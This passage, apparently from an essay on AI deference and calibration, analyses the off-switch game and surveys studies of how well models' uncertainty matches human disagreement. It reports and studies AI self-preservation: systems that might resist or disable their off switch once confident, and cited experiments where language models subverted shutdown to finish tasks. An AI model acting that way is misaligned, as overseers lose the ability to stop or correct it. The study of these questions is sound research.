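An assistant can also propose an action and leave the decision to the person. Researchers study this choice with assistance games, in which a person and a machine both aim to satisfy the person's preferences, but only the person knows them. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a simple version in which a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait while the person decides whether to switch it off.

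In the case with equal stakes, acting at once means sending the alert, which has an expected value of −0.4. Switching off means silence, worth 0. If the robot waits and she makes no mistakes, she allows the alert only when it is better than silence, so waiting is worth 0.8, the same as a perfect answer before subtracting the penalty for asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that if she is rational, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks its plan could be either good or bad for her.

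The result changes when she makes mistakes. For a robot whose beliefs about the value of its plan follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the gain from waiting is

gain = σ² × (average slope of her decision rule) − |μ| × P(she overrules the robot)

Her decision rule gives the probability that she allows a plan of a given value, so its slope is steep if she reliably tells good plans from bad ones. The second term is what the robot would expect to lose if she overruled it at random. Waiting is therefore a better choice when the robot is unsure and she is a good judge. When the possible gain and loss are the same size, as with the alert, the robot should wait only if she is right more often than its own best guess. For example, it should defer to someone who is right 70% of the time if it is 60% sure, but not if it is 90% sure.

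Sometimes a system is right not to defer to a person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and shouldn't let the child switch it off. An overconfident system is hard to correct, but they also warn developers against making a system more uncertain than the evidence justifies, because it then can't do much for its user. In their simulations, the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence.

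*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended the model to other beliefs and other kinds of irrationality. Benavoli and colleagues object that the paper unrealistically represents an irrational person as someone who picks whatever is worst for her. In their 2025 version, the person makes random errors, and the robot learns her utilities from her earlier choices.

The paper proves that a robot will defer to an error-prone person only if it models its uncertainty about her utilities. With a single exact estimate, the robot treats one option as certainly better. Deferring would get it that option most of the time but the worse one when she makes a mistake, so by its estimate deferring is always worse than choosing for itself. In 1,000 simulations with 30 noisy preferences each, robots that used only the best single estimate never deferred. Robots that used any of three approximations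 of the full distribution often did, and the choice of approximation made little difference.

A reward model that predicts a 60% chance of her picking privacy does not meet this requirement. It may assign an exact score gap of 0.41 in favour of privacy and treat her other choices as mistakes. Her decision could change the model's estimate only if the model included a range of possible gaps, with some in favour of safety.

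Forcing a person to choose between options she finds incomparable makes the problem worse, because even a perfectly rational person then looks error-prone. This gives a robot with a single exact estimate a reason to avoid her supervision. Benavoli and colleagues show that letting her record incomparability removes this effect, because if she makes no mistakes, no alternative to deferring to her is better on all her utilities.

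They also show that if communication carries any penalty, a robot without uncertainty never defers, even to a perfectly rational person. They conclude that people who want to stay in control shouldn't penalise a system for contacting them. But questions take up people's attention, and a system that faces no penalty for asking will ask too many. A developer could penalise routine questions but not requests about serious or irreversible actions.

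### When the system becomes sure

Uncertainty about what people value gives a system a reason to defer to them only while that uncertainty lasts. Critics argue that a capable system could keep observing people until it had nothing more to learn from them, and then stop deferring. Worse, a system that expects to become sure later might resist being switched off now, because staying on would let it learn and then act on what it learned.

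One reply is that this does no harm if the system has learned the right values, because it would then override people only when that was better for them. But a system can be sure and wrong, so this reply depends on the system's starting assumptions. Another reply is that real systems will remain uncertain for a long time, and deference is useful while they do. A system also has reason to doubt its estimates because the respondent may not have settled on an exact weight, in which case reporting 0.55 with complete confidence is a mistake.

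The more serious objection is that the model of the person may be wrong. Suppose an assistant is 99% sure that the respondent wants her messages kept private, and assumes that each of her answers is right 75% of the time. She tells it to send an alert. By Bayes' rule, the odds in favour of privacy fall from 99 to 1 to 33 to 1, so the assistant is still 97% sure and treats her instruction as a mistake. If it assumes that errors in her answers are independent, she would have to repeat the instruction four more times before it considered an alert more likely to be right. If its model gave her actual values zero probability, no number of repetitions would be enough.

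Disagreement about facts can have a similar effect. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) models a person and a system that have different information, and proves that the system may then have a reason to disable its off switch even if the person is perfectly rational. For example, an assistant that has read a sender's whole history may expect her to misjudge an alert because she has seen only one message. The system always defers to a rational person who is fully informed, but giving her only some of the missing information can make it less willing to defer. Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge that such differences in belief undermine their guarantees.

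Developers can respond by testing the model of the person on new answers and by reserving some probability for values the model hasn't considered. They can also make obeying a stop command a separate goal that doesn't depend on uncertainty. Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* gives an agent five separate utilities: deference, keeping the off switch accessible, truthfulness, low impact, and a limited reward for its task. Their weights are far enough apart that no gain in task reward can make up for a failure to defer.

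Benavoli and colleagues also recommend giving a stop command strict priority. A fixed bonus for obeying is not enough if tasks can accumulate, because an agent offered a bonus of 100 would do better to keep running if it expects to complete 51 more tasks worth 2 each. They cite experiments by Schlatter and colleagues in which several 2025 language models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, sometimes subverted a shutdown mechanism to finish their tasks.

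Strict priority is easier to define for "stop" than for "be kind" or "protect privacy", because it is usually clear whether a system has stopped. The developer must still decide who may give the command (a toddler in a self-driving car shouldn't be able to) and what happens after the system stops. Benavoli and colleagues compare stopping a system to switching off an aeroplane's autopilot, which is safe only if a qualified pilot is there to take over.

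## Checking whether a system is as unsure as the people it learned from

The decision rules in the last section rely on the system's probabilities. If an assistant gives a 95% chance that a user wants worrying messages kept private, but only 60% of such users do, it will ask too rarely and act against many people's wishes. A developer can check for this by comparing the finished system with people's answers, as long as the check doesn't mix up three quantities:

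- Uncertainty about people is the probability the system gives to each answer, such as a prediction that 60% of people would pick privacy.
- Expressed indecision is how often the system picks an option such as "can't decide".
- Variation is how often its answer changes when someone repeats the question. Language models choose their words partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much.

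A system could correctly predict that people split 60 to 40, yet recommend privacy every time and never pick "can't decide". Another could split its own answers 60 to 40 while predicting that 99% of people agree with whichever answer it has just given.

In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) found that a model's estimate of its own accuracy hardly predicts when it passes a decision to a person. Eight language models predicted human decisions, such as whether a lender approved a loan, and then either acted on the prediction or passed the case to a person. Mixtral 8x7B behaved as if its predictions would be right 97% of the time, yet it tended to pass cases on even when its information was very accurate. GPT-5-mini behaved as if its predictions would be right 80% of the time, but it would act on information that was right only slightly more than half the time.

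### Calibration

A system is calibrated if things it predicts with a given probability happen that often. In this example, one person answers each item:

| Predicted chance that the person picks the first option | Items | Times the person picked it | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100 | 60 | 0 points |
| 90% | 100 | 72 | 18 points |

The system is calibrated at 60% confidence and overconfident at 90%. Its expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy weighted by the number of items, is 9 points.

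Accuracy on majority labels can't reveal this problem. Suppose people split 60 to 40 in favour of the first option on every one of 100 items. The majority label is always the first option, so a model that predicts 60% for that option and one that predicts 99% both score 100%. Measuring calibration against majority labels is even worse, because the 60% model appears underconfident by 40 points and the 99% model looks almost perfect.

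Calibration alone is not enough either. If half the items split 90 to 10 and the other half 30 to 70, a model that predicts 60% for everything is perfectly calibrated but doesn't distinguish the two halves. The Brier score penalizes this. It is the average of (p − y)², where p is the predicted chance that a person picks the first option and y is 1 if they do and 0 if they don't, so lower is better. Always predicting 60% scores 0.24 here, while predicting 90% for the first half and 30% for the second scores 0.15.

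Yadav (2026), in *Two Uncertainties Are Not One*, shows that a fairly accurate model can be badly calibrated. He tested a commercial model, which returns probabilities instead of text, on 142,658 online comments for which the share of raters who called each one toxic was known. The model was fairly good at predicting the majority verdict, scoring 0.79 where guessing scores 0.5. But when it gave a 97% chance that a comment was toxic, only 49% of raters on average had called it toxic, and its confidence had almost no correlation with how much raters disagreed (−0.04). Its answers also barely changed when he repeated the question, so checking whether they varied would not have revealed the problem.

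Asking the model six narrower questions, such as whether the comment was an insult or a threat, helped. The more undecided its answers were, the more people tended to disagree with one another (a correlation of 0.60). The advantage was much smaller on a set of 435 comments used to compare several models, so developers should test this remedy on their own data before relying on it.

### Training a judge to predict the split

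*Judging with Confidence* turns the Brier score into a training reward. A judge model reads two answers, gives a probability p that the second is better, and receives a reward of 1 − (p − y)², where y is 1 if the second answer is labelled better and 0 otherwise. If people prefer the second answer 60% of the time, predicting 100% gives an average reward of 0.60, while predicting 60% gives 0.76, the highest possible average. This is why one label per question can be enough.

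The researchers compared the Brier reward with ordinary fine-tuning on vote shares, using the same total number of labels. The reward method used one label on each of 50,000 prompts, and fine-tuning used ten labels on each of 5,000. For Gemma-2-9B, the average squared error in predicting the split was 0.116 before training, 0.097 after fine-tuning and 0.076 with the Brier reward. They attribute the reward method's lower error to its greater variety of prompts, which is plausible, but the training methods also differed.

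Temperature scaling achieved much of the same gain in calibration without the reward training. It divides a model's scores by a single number chosen on separate data, and it left Gemma with an average calibration gap of 8.3 points, slightly better than the 8.8 points with the Brier reward. The reward worked clearly better for Qwen-2.5-7B, with a gap of 10.2 points against 15.3 for temperature scaling. Training with the reward also made Qwen less sensitive to the order of the answers. When the answers were swapped, it gave the same verdict 90% of the time after training, compared with 50% when it was simply asked for a probability.

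Because another language model supplied the labels for these tests, the researchers also checked the models on 1,000 items that three people had judged. The trained Gemma model agreed with the majority 73% of the time, compared with 66% for GPT-4. But agreement with the majority doesn't show that either model could predict how divided people were.

### How close a system can get

Even a perfect system usually won't match a small group of people exactly. Two groups of ten people drawn from a population that splits 60 to 40 will produce the same vote count only about 18% of the time. A developer should therefore compare the system's distance from people with the distance between two groups of people.

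Bakshi, Wang and Shahid (2026), in *Evaluating Human-LLM Alignment on Visualization Preference*, simulated the second group. For each of 24 pairs of charts, ten people picked the better chart or "equal", and five models each answered ten times. For GPT-4V, GPT-5 Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the average distance from the panel was about four times that of a perfectly calibrated predictor. Each of these models was more certain than the panel on 21 to 24 pairs, compared with about 11 for such a predictor.

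The fifth model, Phi-4, came much closer to the panel's spread. But it misidentified the type of chart or failed to name one in 57% of its answers, so its uncertainty seems to have come from failing to interpret the charts.

A natural benchmark for predictions about one person is how well her own earlier answers predict her later ones. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, used a survey that asked the same people some of its questions twice. Repeated answers matched with a score of 81.6 out of 100. A language model given a detailed description of each person scored 72.7, which is 89% of the human score. Predicting that each person would give the average of everyone else's answers scored higher, at 75.6, without using any information about the person.

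Ahn and colleagues then looked only at how each person differed from the average. About 61% of this variation was stable between sessions, and the model explained about 5%. Fine-tuning another model on people's answers raised the spread of its answers from 63% to 93% of the human spread, but made it worse at predicting how individuals would answer specific questions. A developer could get the same result by shuffling correct answers between people, which keeps the spread but ruins the individual predictions.

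A model's accuracy can exceed a person's retest rate. The invented respondent chooses privacy over safety 60% of the time, so two of her answers match 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), but a model that always predicts privacy is right 60% of the time. Exceeding her retest rate therefore doesn't show that the model predicts her answers better than she could. The limit on its accuracy is how often she gives her usual answer.

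Consistent answers are not evidence that a system matches the people it learned from. In *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), 23 of 31 models playing survey respondents were at least as consistent as real people.

### Coin flips, handing over and "it depends"

In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) compared models' indecision with people's, using the kidney questions from McElfresh and colleagues' experiments. They tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, three Gemini models (1.5 Pro, 2.0 Flash and 2.5 Pro), DeepSeek-V3 and R1, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B.

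When they had to choose a patient, people went against their group's majority in 17.3% of answers, while the models departed from their own usual choice in only 0.2% to 6.2%. Comparing one model with a crowd is reasonable because, as Dickerson and colleagues point out, a single deployed system may answer everybody. The models' lack of variation is a serious problem if the system only names a patient, but less of one if it also reports how people would split.

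People chose to flip a coin in about 30% of their answers, but the models hardly ever did. Even Claude 3.5 Haiku, which flipped most often among the models, did so far less than people. The researchers then replaced "flip a coin" with four other wordings of the undecided option: both patients deserve the kidney, neither does, they are too similar, or "I need more information". Indecision remained rare under every wording, although the wording noticeably changed how often Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash expressed it. A test with only one undecided option can therefore give a misleading rate of indecision.

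Fine-tuning four open models on people's answers made them flip coins, but often on the wrong questions. More than 60% of their flips were on questions where the person had chosen a patient, and they missed more than 75% of people's flips. This is roughly what random flipping would produce. If people flip 30% of the time, a model that flips at random will misplace 70% of its flips. But the test was too strict, because the models had no information about who was answering. If three people in ten would flip on a question, even a perfect model of the group can't identify which three. A fairer test would have the model predict the share of people who flip.

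Models seem much more likely to leave a moral decision to a person than to chance. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave six models dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should save, and the models passed 68% to 100% of them to a human. Training probably encourages models to hand over serious decisions and discourages them from deciding who lives by coin toss, so a low rate of coin flips doesn't show that a model will always make the choice itself.

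The answer options also affect whether a model appears to act on its stated values. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models which of two values should generally come first, then gave them 3,000 dilemmas where each action favoured certain values. The researchers ranked 16 values from each set of answers and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. In some versions, models could also answer "equal" or "it depends".

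| Where neutral answers were allowed | Correlation between stated and revealed rankings |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | Varied widely, and was about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Only in the general questions | Higher, at about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| In the general questions and the dilemmas | Near zero or negative for many models |

The rankings left out neutral answers, which made up 48% to 100% of each model's answers to the general questions. In the second version, this meant the stated ranking included only the clearer preferences, which matched the models' choices better. In the third, many models gave so few definite answers to the dilemmas that there was little to base a ranking on. A model that was neutral on 99% of them would have only 30 dilemmas left for ranking 16 values. The low correlation therefore doesn't show that the models act against their stated values.

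The study also shows that a model can be undecided even when its answers don't vary. Mahajan and colleagues set the temperature to zero, so the models' answers would hardly change if the questions were repeated, yet the models often gave undecided answers. It is harder to judge whether they did so too often, because no people answered the same questions and "it depends" is a reasonable reply when asked whether privacy should generally come before truthfulness.

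### Adding randomness

If models are too sure, a developer could try making them less so. Kwon, Vecchietti and colleagues (2026) did this in *Dropouts in Confidence* with 32 open models, using dilemmas from the Moral Machine, a large survey about self-driving cars with failed brakes. They used dropout, which randomly switches off some of the connections that determine how words in the text influence each other. Developers normally use dropout only in training, but they applied it while the models answered.

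The researchers measured uncertainty by entropy, which is 1 when a model gives both options 50%, 0.72 when it gives one of them 80%, and 0 when it is certain. They divided it into two parts:

total entropy = average entropy within each dilemma + mutual information

Total entropy is the entropy of the model's average probability across all dilemmas. Mutual information measures how much its answers differ from one dilemma to another. If a model gives "Case 1" an 80% chance in each of two dilemmas, the total entropy is 0.72 and the mutual information is zero. If it gives "Case 1" an 80% chance in one and 20% in the other, the total entropy rises to 1 and the mutual information to 0.28, although the model is just as sure about each dilemma as before.

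Dropout raised total entropy and mutual information, but left the average entropy within each dilemma almost unchanged. So on average, the models did not become less sure about individual dilemmas. Their habit of favouring "Case 1" or "Case 2" may have weakened. Dropout could also have added random differences between dilemmas, which would count as mutual information.

Kwon and colleagues also measured how strongly nine features, such as age or the number of lives at stake, affected each model's choices, and how far these effects were from those on people's choices. With 10% dropout, the distance shrank for 24 of the 32 models, grew for seven and stayed the same for one. For Llama-3.1-70B, it fell from 0.70 to 0.55.

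This could happen without the model understanding people's values any better. Suppose being young raises a character's chance of survival by 50 points in people's choices and by 90 in a model's. If 30% of the model's answers become coin tosses, the effect of youth in its choices falls to 63 points, which is closer to people's. If that effect had started at 40, it would fall to 28, which is further away. This explanation fits Kwon and colleagues' finding that dropout could make alignment worse on age and species, two of the features that mattered most to people in the original survey.

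A small check with human raters suggests the same thing. For Qwen3-1.7B, the model whose alignment improved most, dropout reduced the average squared error in predicting people's choices from 0.369 to 0.263. Always predicting 50% would give an error of 0.25 or less. I think the results mostly reflect less extreme answers, though dropout may do something more, given the correlation between mutual information and improved alignment. The researchers say that dropout doesn't guarantee better alignment and that models should ideally learn uncertainty from data.

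Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, offer a better test, which compares methods at the same retest reliability so that random answers aren't mistaken for human variety. When language models play survey respondents, their opinions on unrelated issues are too closely linked. Raising the temperature or adding life stories weakens these links, but on one Qwen model it also reduced retest reliability to between 33% and 59% of the human level. When the researchers made the simulated people answer more consistently, the improvement disappeared.

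Higher temperatures don't solve the problem either. In *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026), models often produced endless random text before their answers varied as much as people's. Dickerson and colleagues found that at a temperature of 2, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 almost always flipped the coin but also often wrote gibberish.

### Newer models

The kidney and dropout studies tested models that are several generations old, so their exact rates shouldn't be applied to current systems. Newer studies address different questions, but several find the same overconfidence. The chart study included Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 Chat. Bang and colleagues tested GPT-6.1-Sol in October 2026. Its simulated Democrats and Republicans varied within their parties only 41% as much as real ones, less than those simulated by either of the smaller open models in the study.

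*LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) found that models' labels were furthest from people's where people disagreed most. For GPT-5.4-mini, the distance was 0.45 on texts where annotators agreed fully and 0.65 where they disagreed fully. On factual questions, *ConfidenceBench* (2026) found that the most accurate of 15 models was not the best calibrated, and newer models were not always better calibrated than older ones. Yadav also compared 14 recent models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, but used only 56 comments and judged accuracy by the majority verdict.

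### A checklist of failures

| Failure | How it shows |
|---|---|
| Overconfidence about people | Far fewer than 90% of the items predicted at 90% go that way |
| The same prediction for everything | Calibration looks good, but the Brier score is no better than for predicting the overall average every time |
| Missing indecision | The system rarely picks an undecided option where many people do, under several wordings |
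| Misplaced indecision | It is undecided as often as people, but on different questions |
| Noise instead of doubt | Its spread matches people's, but it contradicts itself more often than they do or makes mistakes on easy questions |
| No knowledge of the individual | It predicts a person's answers no better than other people's average does |
| Sensitivity to format | Its answers change when someone swaps the options or rewords the question |
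| Wrong strengths | It picks the right winners, but its score gaps don't follow how much people care, which the Pearson Distance Correlation can reveal |
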